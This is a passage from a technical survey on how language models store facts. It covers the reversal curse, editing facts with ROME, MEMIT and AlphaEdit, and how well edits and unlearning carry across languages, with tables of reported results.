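A comparison across training checkpoints avoids this problem. Elhelo and colleagues looked at cases where OLMo-3-7B could already give a fact in one format and had some competence in another. In 47.9% of these cases, the model could not yet give the fact in the second format. However, they counted the model as competent in a format once it could give a quarter of the facts in it, so some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill at the format.

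### A procedure for one fact

Someone who wants to measure how a model holds a particular fact could proceed as follows. Each step supports a different claim.

1. Choose the fact, several wordings, the unit, the type of ablation and the measure of success before looking at any results. Record the right answer's lead for each wording. If the model answers correctly, one can claim that it recalls the fact in those wordings.
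2. Measure activity and direct effects in an intact run. These show how concentrated activity and direct support are during that run, but not how widely the fact is stored.
3. Replace each component alone, using its values from prompts about other subjects with the same relation. If the model loses the answer, the component is necessary for that prompt. If it keeps the answer, the component may still matter, so compare the fall in the logit with the direct effect to look for self-repair.
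4. Remove growing groups of components in several orders, alongside random groups of the same size. The smallest group that loses the answer sets an upper limit on $r$. If the logit stays flat and then collapses whatever the order, the components probably back each other up. If it falls steadily, their contributions probably add up.
5. Search for a sufficient set by giving everything outside it values from another prompt, then exclude that set and search again. Two separate sets show that the fact is redundant for the chosen unit and wording, and the number found is a lower limit.
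6. Test each set on new wordings, on other facts about the same subject and on other subjects with the same relation. If it affects only the chosen fact, one can claim that it is specific to that fact and not part of a general skill.
7. To test for storage, teach the model a new fact and transfer only the weights in question to a copy that has not learned it, as Nief and colleagues did. If the copy gains the fact, those weights hold enough of what the first model learned to supply it. The claim covers only newly taught facts.

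## Training experiments: a fact and its reverse

The measurements described so far give a model the subject of a fact and test for the attribute. Experimenters can also give the attribute and ask for the subject. If a model stored each fact as a single item, learning it in one direction should be enough to answer in both. Invented facts allow the cleanest test, because the experimenters know whether the subject or the attribute came first in the training text.

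Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about made-up celebrities. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for others. A third group appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences are reversible. Each fact came in 30 wordings, and the test questions used new wordings.

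| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

This failure is called the reversal curse. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so it did not seem to have even a weak trace of the reverse fact. Larger datasets and other models gave the same pattern. But a model can reverse a sentence in its prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored in weights.

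Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When the researchers took the pairs it got right and asked for the parent's child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because they did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

### Why one order does not train the other

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyse a very simple model with one matrix, $\Theta$. When each token has its own input dimension, the entry $\Theta_{AB}$ is the logit of B after A. One step of next-token training on "A, B" changes the entries for each possible next token $t$ by

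$$\Delta\Theta_{At} = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t=B] - p(t \mid A)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbf{1}[t=B]$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. All of these entries are in A's row. The reverse fact needs a larger $\Theta_{BA}$, which is in B's row and doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for random, nearly perpendicular token vectors, even if the model sees every other pair in both orders. The loss on the training sentences can become as small as one likes while the loss on the missing reverse stays large.

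The associative memory described earlier has the same asymmetry. Storing the forward fact adds $v_B k_A^{\top}$ to the matrix. Looking up B then returns $v_B\,(k_A \cdot k_B)$, which is close to zero if the keys barely overlap. Recalling A from B would require a second term, $v_A k_B^{\top}$. Multiplying $v_B$ by the transposed matrix would recover $k_A$, but a transformer doesn't perform that multiplication. It also uses one vector, $k_B$, to recognize B and another, $v_B$, to predict it, and nothing in the forward sentence links the two.

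Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested how much this mismatch matters. They trained small transformers on invented facts, giving both orders of every fact about one group of entities and only one order of every fact about another. The models learned to reverse facts when each entity was a single learned vector, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first) between 0.81 and 0.98. Accuracy on the reverse was 0.0% at every depth they tried when each entity instead had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname.

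Next-token training can teach reversal when a model learns a single vector for each entity, so the one-sided update in the simple model is only part of the explanation. Wang and Sun suggest that names create two obstacles. First, lower layers represent a name the model has read, upper layers represent a name it is about to produce, and training doesn't make the two representations match. Second, entities with overlapping names activate some of the same neurons, so learning about one disturbs what the model has learned about the other. Using the same token vectors for input and output did not help, so the mismatch must lie deeper in the network. Reverse recall improved when they trained the model to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of its tokens, though it got worse as more entities shared each part of a name. This design required them to know in advance where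 in the network the entities are represented.

A much smaller change to the training text can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which don't contain information about who is married to whom. A pretrained model with 1 billion weights answered up to 50% of reverse questions correctly when trained with these sentences, and almost none without them.

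Their explanation can be illustrated with four weights for one pair of people:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A \to A & B \to A \\ A \to B & B \to B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & b \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Forward training sets the lower-left weight to 1, and the identity sentences set the two diagonal weights to 1. No training sentence determines $b$, the weight for the reverse. But in the one-layer model they analyse, gradient descent favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For this matrix, the square of the norm is $3 + b^2 + 2|1-b|$, which is 5 when $b = 0$ and has a minimum of 4 at $b = 1$. Adding the reverse fact makes the matrix simpler, because a single input-output pattern then produces all four weights. Without the identity sentences, the norm is smallest when every weight except A → B is zero.

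The full proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, which builds in the fact that the two relations are inverses. It does not show how a model would learn this fact.

### Objectives that restore reverse recall

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what changes inside a model when a different training objective restores reverse recall. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with two alternatives. *Masked language modelling* hides some tokens and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. *Masked fine-tuning* keeps a standard left-to-right model, but gives it a copy of the sentence with some parts hidden and trains it to predict the complete sentence that follows.

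Their datasets contained many of the facts in both orders. The test facts appeared only as "A > B", and the models had to supply A when given B. Models trained with next-token prediction scored close to 0%.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either one, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal: 1,000 entities, 20 relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
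| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

A fourth dataset, a hierarchy of invented categories, showed the same broad contrast. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the first two columns don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because one uses BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the other uses Gemma-3 4B.

Hiding A during training made the difference, as the last column shows. When A is hidden, the model has to predict it from the relation and B, which is very close to practising the reverse question. In a further sweep on Simple Reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues varied whether A, the relation and B could be hidden. With masked fine-tuning, every version that sometimes hid A gave some reverse recall, and no other version did. With masked language modelling, hiding A alone did not work reliably, and only the version that hid both A and B succeeded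 consistently.

They conclude that a model must be trained to predict A to recall the reverse. This holds for their experiments, but the identity sentences show that the model need not be trained to predict A *from B*.

To see whether the successful models had merged the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations inside the MLPs just before the model answered. Across 20 facts, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. After training with masked language modelling, they were about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts.

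The researchers also tested whether a fixed transformation turns any fact into its reverse, which is possible even if the two representations are far apart. They subtracted the activations for each reverse from those for its forward fact, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from differences between two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. The researchers interpret both results as signs that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

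The evidence for separate storage is suggestive at best. One prompt leads to B and the other to A, so the activations could differ even if both answers came from the same weights. The classifier would also miss any nonlinear link, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. Damaging the weights that support the forward answer, then checking whether the reverse survives, would test storage more directly. The study's strongest result is about behaviour, namely that a model can pass a reversal test because its training included predicting the reverse.

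### A structure that serves both directions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, report models that did learn a shared structure from ordinary next-token prediction. They trained transformers with 206 million weights from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother is. A model could work out the missing parents from the facts about sons, daughters and spouses.

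All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Whether they could supply the missing parents depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With weight decay below 1.0, the models consistently failed. At higher settings, some models reached nearly perfect accuracy, but others with the same setting and a different random start still failed.

To see what distinguished them, Kim and colleagues took the residual stream at the two people's names, $s$ and $o$, and fitted a matrix $M_r$ for each relation, so that the score

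$$s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

is close to 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. In a successful model, this score picked out the right person over 95% of the time in the best of layers 6 to 9. In a failed model it stayed low, often close to the one in three expected from guessing.

A single matrix of this kind can serve both directions, because $s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$. If $M_r$ represents "husband", its transpose should represent "wife". In the successful model, the transposed matrices identified the inverse relations with high accuracy, although the researchers had fitted the matrices only to the original relations. This is better evidence of a shared structure than a high score on reverse questions alone, but fitting a matrix to a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that matrix.

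The shared structure also affected editing. Kim and colleagues edited each model to give a woman a new husband by fine-tuning the output matrix of one MLP, and repeated this for 50 facts per model. Successful and failed models both learned the new husband almost perfectly. The successful models usually also updated their answers about who the new husband's wife was and who the children's father was, while the failed ones almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the best fitted matrix explained 94% of the variance in the score for how well edits carried over to related facts. This score averages the reverse fact with other facts that follow from the edit, so it doesn't measure the reverse alone.

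Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found separate representations and the other a shared one:

| | Coda-Forno and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What restored the reverse | Hiding parts of the sentence | Next-token prediction with strong weight decay |
| Facts | Many are isolated pairs | Family relations that constrain one another |
| Words shared by question and answer | Usually none | The family name |
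| Where they measured activations | Just before the answer | At the two names |

Training from scratch can't be the whole explanation, because Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained their Simple Reversal models from scratch, with thousands of facts in both orders, and next-token prediction still failed. The family name probably makes the second task easier. The model can copy "Scott Wall" from the question and then only has to choose a first name, whereas the title of an invented film gives no clue to its director's name. The family facts also imply one another, so a structure that captures the whole family takes less space than a long list of facts. Weight decay favors such compact structures, much as the preference for a small nuclear norm does in the identity-bridge model.

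Transformers can therefore learn a structure that serves both directions, but not reliably, even when the data favour it. Kim and colleagues have not checked whether such structures are common in large pretrained models. They expect different kinds of knowledge to take different forms.

### Recalling an answer and recognizing it

The gap between the directions is much smaller in large models than in the experiments with invented facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the entity that comes second in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. They first checked whether a model had stored the fact by giving it the article up to the point where the answer appears.

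When GPT-5 was not allowed to reason first, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

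But a model can recognize the answer to a reverse question by using only the forward association. Asked who directed *A Journey Through Time* and given four names, it can recall what each person did and choose the one that fits. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models do something like this. They fine-tuned chat models on the same invented celebrities and asked for the name that matches a description. The results for Llama 3 8B are typical:

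| Order in training | Naming the person | Choosing from four names |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Both rows describe the same model, which learned some celebrities name first and others description first. When the name had come first in training, the model could hardly ever produce it but usually recognized it among the options. When the description had come first, the model could usually produce the name but recognized it little more often than the 25% expected from guessing. The two tasks therefore don't seem to draw on one association that works in either direction, since a model that can name the person should then also be able to pick out the name. When Lin and colleagues had models write down the most relevant fact before choosing, that fact began with a person's name in 70 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question.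 Recognition in these tests seems to start from the names, so it works only if the model has learned to go from name to description.

Recognition is therefore weak evidence for a shared store. Checking candidates can't explain the 74% recall rate, because a recall test gives the model no candidates to check. The most likely explanation is that the models often saw both orders in training. Facts on Wikipedia also appear in other articles, books and quizzes, some of which put the entities in the opposite order. A model trained on both orders could do well in both directions by keeping two separate associations, but a shared structure like the one in the family models could produce the same scores. The test can't distinguish the two because nobody controlled which orders the models saw. If a model's training text is public, researchers could count how often each order occurs and test whether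 reverse recall disappears for facts that appear in only one order.

Letting GPT-5 reason before answering narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored. Reasoning may do this partly by letting the model propose candidate answers and check each one in the direction it knows. This again would not require a shared store.

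### Editing one direction

If a model stores the two directions separately, changing one should leave the other alone. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to test this. In one example, the edit changes "Paris is the capital of" from France to England. The reverse question then asks for the capital of England, which should now be Paris. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B:

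| Method | Edited statement | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, a later method that also changes weights | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE, which adds a separate memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The newer Qwen3 8B behaved in the same way, with 98.1% on the edited statement and 0.3% on the reverse question after ROME edits.

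BAKE is a harder test than the one with invented celebrities, because the model already has an answer to the reverse question. It stores London as the capital of England, and the edit never mentions London. The edit might create an association between England and Paris that is too weak to outrank London. However, most of the methods that change weights did not raise the probability of "Paris" at all, and some lowered it, so competition from London can't fully explain the failure.

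The yes-or-no column overstates what the edits achieved. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, point out that BAKE assumes a starting score of zero on these questions without measuring it. Its filter removes facts for which the unedited model already prefers the new answer to the open question, but a model that doesn't prefer the new answer there can still answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is the capital of England. The two unedited models they measured scored 30.6% and 18.2%. A score of about 30% after an edit may therefore be no improvement.

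Those two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, are diffusion language models. They fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides, so they don't have the left-to-right restriction that many explanations give as the cause of the reversal curse. Edits to the forward statement still did not carry over to the reverse question. In LLaDA, the new answer to the reverse question ranked above the old one in 22.4% of cases before editing and 22.5% afterwards. In Dream, the figures were 20.3% and 20.1%.

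Guo and colleagues then wrote two associations into the same early MLP layer, one from subject to attribute and one from attribute to subject. They fitted each to many partly hidden versions of the statement. The new answer now won on 63.2% of reverse questions in LLaDA and 83.6% in Dream.

The second association is necessary because, by the rank-one formula given earlier for ROME, an edit affects another key only to the extent that the two keys overlap. In LLaDA, a reverse question activated only 8% of a forward edit. Adding an edit whose key came from the attribute's side raised this to 56%, and using the full set of partly hidden versions raised it to 61%. Prompts about other subjects activated only 3%.

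## Comparisons across languages: one fact, several encodings

Translating a question changes nearly all of its tokens but not the fact needed to answer it. If a model stored each fact once, correcting it in English would also correct it in Chinese, whereas if it stored a copy for each language, every copy would need its own correction. Most of the evidence fits an intermediate account, in which languages share part of the recall mechanism but each uses its own steps to reach the shared part and to produce an answer from it.

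Wrong answers alone don't show whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to access it. Suppose a model names the Colosseum's country in English but not in Bengali. It may have stored the association in a form that only English text can retrieve, which is a storage failure for Bengali. It could also be an access failure, where the model has a shared store but can't reach it from the Bengali name, or retrieves the right country but can't write it in Bengali.

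### Evidence for a shared core

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated a concept of largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Larger models had more shared circuitry. But "small" and "large" are common words with close equivalents in most languages, so this result doesn't show that rarer facts, such as the location of a building, are shared in the same way.

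*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of English and other languages. Shared circuits formed even when no language dominated the training data, so sharing does not require the model to use English as its internal language. Changing a small set of features in the final layers changed the language of the output. The entity cell that responded to "Paris" in several scripts suggests that languages can also converge early in the network.

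Consistent answers across languages are weaker evidence that the languages share a representation of a fact. Ifergan and others found that a model can answer consistently in two languages without a shared representation, and that edits carry over better between languages with the same script (cited in Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*).

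### Edits that stay in one language

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) edited single facts in Llama-2 7B and scored, out of 100, how well the model's answers matched the new ones. ROME edits made in English scored 96.1 in English and 49.9 in Chinese. Edits made in Chinese scored 72.2 in Chinese and 44.1 in English.

A score near 50 may mean no transfer, even though it seems to show that about half of each edit carried over. A simple fine-tuning method that mostly failed in English, scoring 53.5, still scored 51.8 in Chinese. Its scores in the other languages are also a rough baseline for no transfer. ROME scored well above that baseline in German (60.8 against 39.8) but not in Thai (35.4 against 36.4).

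Wu and colleagues raised the Chinese score to 94.8 by training the model to apply edits stated in English to Chinese questions. Their method supplies each edit as text instead of writing it into the weights, so the result shows that the model can transfer a supplied fact between languages, which is a different ability from recalling one.

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote the *CLM-Bench* dataset in Chinese first because datasets translated from English contain few of the people and works that matter in Chinese text. They used a language model to write 1,010 facts with false targets, on subjects such as Chinese literature, and to produce English versions. They reviewed the results by hand, then used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits at once in Llama 3 8B.

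| Language of the edits | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

English edits seem to carry over better than Chinese ones, but this too may come from the unedited model scoring differently in the two languages. PMET, another editing method, scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the edits were in, as if it had changed almost nothing. If those are roughly the unedited model's scores, the MEMIT edits carried over in neither direction. Hu and colleagues also show an example in which a model was edited to give one false answer about a fact in Chinese and a different one in English, and it gave each answer in the language of that edit.

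### Perpendicular edits in two dimensions

To explain this independence, Hu and colleagues compared the changes that Chinese and English edits made to one MLP matrix. The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.03 to 0.04, so they were nearly perpendicular.

Suppose an English question about the Colosseum produces the key $(1, 0)$ and a Chinese one produces the key $(0, 1)$. An English edit that adds $r$ to the output changes the matrix by $r\,(1, 0)$. Multiplying this change by the Chinese key gives zero, so the Chinese answer stays the same. A later Chinese edit can add a different vector without changing the English answer. One matrix can therefore return India for the English question and France for the Chinese one.

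The added values can be perpendicular too. Suppose the English edit adds $(1, 0)$ to the output, but producing the same new answer in Chinese requires adding $(0.3, 0.95)$. Even if both questions had the same key, the edit would push the Chinese output in the wrong direction. Multiplying the edit by 0.3 would make the first coordinate correct but leave the second at 0 instead of 0.95.

The cosine between two rank-one edit matrices is the cosine between their values multiplied by the cosine between their key parts. If the values have a cosine of 0.3 and the key parts have a cosine of 0.1, the matrices have a cosine of 0.03. The values can therefore agree moderately even when the cosine between the matrices is as low as the one Hu and colleagues report. They also describe the neurons most changed by the two sets of edits as largely disjoint, but at 1,000 edits around half of those neurons were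 the same.

Edits made in both languages at once came very close to the sum of the separate edits, with a cosine above 0.976. A least-squares method like MEMIT should produce this result when the keys barely overlap, so it adds little independent evidence about storage. Hu and colleagues also examined only one layer in detail and did not compare two English wordings of the same edit. More fundamentally, they measured what the edits added, not how the model stored the original fact. A model could hold that fact in one shared place and still receive perpendicular edits if the editor writes them where the representations of the two languages have not yet converged.

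### Two ways for an edit to miss

Verma and colleagues separated the two problems in the example. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and tested the edits in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

Let $r_1$ be what an English edit adds to the layer's output, and $r_2$ what an edit made directly in the other language would add. The share of the English edit that reaches the other language's key is $\alpha$, given by the rank-one formula for ROME. The English edit therefore delivers $\alpha r_1$ where $r_2$ is needed. Splitting $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a perpendicular part, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_\perp$, gives

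$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

by Pythagoras' theorem. If $\alpha$ is near zero, the edit barely changes the other language's representation. If $r_\perp$ is large, the edit changes it in the wrong direction, and no adjustment of $\alpha$ can help.

Both problems occurred. For ROME edits at layer 20 of Llama, $\alpha$ averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. In all four languages, the perpendicular part was at least about 0.9 times as long as $r_1$ and made up most of the gap.

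The second problem remains even when the best layer is chosen for each fact. For each of 82 facts, Verma and colleagues tried seven layers from 4 to 28 and kept the one that gave the smallest perpendicular part, which requires knowing $r_2$ in advance. This lowered the averages from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80. The best layer also varied widely. For Hindi, it ranged from 4 to 24, and the most common choice was best for only 27 facts.

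Verma and colleagues also could not predict the missing direction from the English edit. They used three kinds of statistical model to predict $r_2$ from $r_1$, and these explained at most 3.6% of the variance in $r_2$. They prove that no correction based only on $r_1$ and $\alpha$ can remove the part of $r_2$ that $r_1$ and $\alpha$ do not determine, though a correction that also used the keys or the prompts might do better.

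They then trained Llama to give translated facts similar representations at the subject's last token, which should mainly raise $\alpha$. The arrows show the values before and after this training.

| Language | Share of edit that arrives, $\alpha$ | Perpendicular part | New answer preferred to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
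| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

After the training, much more of each edit transferred across languages, but the perpendicular part hardly shrank and success improved in only two languages. The training also lowered the model's score on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points.

However, the geometry does not predict success very well. On average in this experiment, the total gap shrank slightly for German, where edits became less successful, and grew for Urdu, where they became more successful. Before this training, the rank correlation between the gap and the loss from editing in English instead of the other language was only 0.11 to 0.22. ROME also worked poorly on this dataset to begin with, as its English edits succeeded only 50.8% of the time even in English.

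AlphaEdit's results in Llama are clearer. Its English edits succeeded 97.0% of the time in English, 89.6% in German and 54 to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The figures for the last three languages probably overstate the transfer. The ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's typically grew by only 18 to 33% in those languages, compared with about 2,600-fold in English and 100-fold in German. In many of the apparent successes, the model must have preferred the "new" answer before the edit.

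In Gemma, by contrast, AlphaEdit edits made in English on CounterFact changed the answers in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese more than edits made in those languages did. Either English edits can carry over well in some models, or these edits were so strong that they also affected many unrelated prompts.

### How much of the mismatch is due to language?

The study's most useful control uses only English statements. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues compared the original edit with edits for an English paraphrase, the reverse statement in English, and each translation.

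| Second edit | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.72 |
| English reverse statement | 0.83 |
| German | 0.83 |
| Urdu | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1.03 |

Much of the mismatch appears even when the language stays the same, and a German translation is no further from the original than the same fact stated in reverse. Hindi, Urdu and Chinese translations increase the mismatch by about 0.25 on average compared with the paraphrase.

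The paraphrase result also makes it harder to treat the mismatch as evidence of how facts are stored. ROME's search for a value may settle on different outputs that work equally well, and in another language the value also has to promote a different word. Part of $r_\perp$ may therefore reflect how the model produces the answer rather than how it stores the fact. Repeating the search on the same English prompt would show how much of the mismatch comes from the method. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared representations.

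### Forgetting carries further than editing

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors, into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish. They also wrote the Chinese and Hindi versions in Latin letters. They scored forgetting with a statistical test that, in TOFU's standard version, compares the model with one that never learned the facts. A p-value above 0.1 counts as success because the test then detects no significant difference between the two models.

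Most unlearning methods failed across languages, but in the multilingual models they had also failed within English, so their failure across languages is weak evidence about transfer. The exception was UNLEARN, an earlier method by the same researchers, which removes the directions in weight space associated with the target facts. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 scored 0.20 in Spanish and 0.25 in Italian, which both counted as successes, but only 0.04 in Hindi. The score rose to 0.17 when the Hindi was written in Latin letters, so script affects transfer even within one language. Forgetting usually transferred better from English to other languages than in the opposite direction.

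Lizzo and Heck then split the directions for each language into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder specific to one. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's remainder made it forget them almost only in that language. An answer in Spanish thus seems to need both the shared part and the Spanish part. The facts therefore appear to be distributed over shared and language-specific weights, rather than stored as a self-sufficient copy for each language. This evidence covers only newly taught facts.

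Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested two goals, forgetting a fact in every language and forgetting it in one language only. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about events after its release, in ten languages, and then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time. The scores measure overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1, averaged over the choice of language. These are for the first goal:

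| Model | Target facts, same language | Target facts, other languages | Related facts, same language | Related facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the target facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

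Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because the target facts score higher in the other languages than in the language of unlearning. But all these scores are below 0.21, the score of a model that never learned the facts, so on average the methods lowered the scores too far. They also damaged related facts, such as those about another hurricane of the same season. NPO protected these only in the language of unlearning, where it also trained the model to keep them.

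The averages hide large asymmetries between languages. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.009 in Bengali. With gradient ascent, unlearning in English or Japanese removed the target facts from almost all languages, but unlearning in Arabic left an average score of 0.22 in the other languages.

No method preserved the facts in the languages where the model was supposed to keep them. Scores in those languages fell from 0.81 to between 0.10 and 0.18.

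The two studies measure forgetting differently, so their apparent disagreement about how well it carries over may not be a real one. Shao and colleagues' scores count a model reduced to nonsense as having forgotten, because its output has little overlap with the right answer. The same model would fail the statistical test in TOFU, which compares it with a model that never learned the facts, because that model doesn't produce nonsense.

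Forgetting may also transfer across languages better than editing because it is easier to achieve. If an answer depends on both a shared part and a language-specific part, breaking the shared part removes the answer in every language. An edit must make the network produce a particular new answer, which may require a different change for each language.

### Finding experts through inconsistent answers

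Models can often recall a fact in some languages but not in others. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used this inconsistency in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. They studied GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are mixture-of-experts models like Mixtral but choose eight of 128 experts for each token in each layer. They asked the models difficult questions, such as which species is first associated with making stone tools (*Homo habilis*), in 12 to 42 languages.

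For each question, the search worked as follows:

1. Sort the languages into those with right and wrong answers.
2. Record how heavily the model used each expert in each language, and subtract that expert's average use in the language.
3. Leave out the first and last few layers and any expert that many questions use heavily.
4. Keep experts that the model used significantly and substantially more when it answered correctly, up to 25 per question.

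Bandarkar and colleagues then deactivated these experts and asked the question again. On average they deactivated about 20 of 5,760 experts in GLM and 17 of 6,144 in Qwen.

| Experts deactivated | Right answers lost, GLM | Right answers lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

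The second row shows that these experts are not needed for answering questions in general. Most of the experts found for a question were unique to it. They were spread fairly evenly over the layers searched, with a slight concentration in layers 26 to 40 of GLM.

With the chosen experts deactivated, the model still answered correctly in more than half of the cases. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that it often used another route, since deactivation occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one. Facts that the model knew in over 80% of the languages were much harder to disrupt, which would be consistent with greater redundancy. Increasing the use of the chosen experts did not help in languages where the model had failed, perhaps because the experts lacked the input they needed.

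One weakness is that the recording includes activity on the answer's tokens, so some of the experts may help to write "Homo habilis" once the model has started the name. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds experts involved in retrieving the fact but doesn't show that those experts store it.

### Telling a missing fact from a missing route

A correct answer in any one language shows that the model holds the fact in some form. To find out why it fails in Bengali, an experimenter could copy the representation of the Colosseum's name from an English run into the Bengali run, at a layer before the attribute appears in that representation. If the model then answers correctly, the problem was in reading the Bengali name. If it still fails, the experimenter could ask for the answer in English to check whether the problem lies in writing the Bengali word.

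A failure on that last test would be hard to interpret, because switching languages is itself difficult. When Shao and colleagues made their unlearned models answer in a different language from the question, scores for the target facts fell from 0.066 to 0.024 on average, but scores for facts the models were supposed to keep fell too.

These tests can reveal a failure of access, but they don't show whether two languages that both give the right answer rely on the same weights. Deactivating experts is a more direct test. In GLM, it left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language, as one would expect if the languages shared those experts. But Bandarkar and colleagues chose the experts by comparing all the languages at once, which made them more likely to pick experts that several languages use. A stricter version would choose the experts using half of the languages and test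 the effect of deactivating them on the other half. If the model could no longer give the answers in those languages either, but could still recall other facts, the two halves would have to share something needed to recall the missing facts.

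## Derived and composite facts: what follows from an edited fact

Some questions depend on two facts at once. To name the capital of the country where gelato originated, a model needs to know where gelato comes from and what that country's capital is. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, edited a model so that gelato came from Portugal, which should change the answer from Rome to Lisbon. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the entity that links the two facts (here, the country) the bridge. A model could answer in three ways, and the edit affects each one differently:

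1. *A memorized composite.* The model has learned to go straight from gelato to Rome. It still answers "Rome", because the edit did not touch this association.
2. *A silent computation.* Some layers work out the country and later layers look up its capital, before the model writes anything. The answer becomes "Lisbon" if the later layers find Portugal, and stays "Rome" if they still find Italy.
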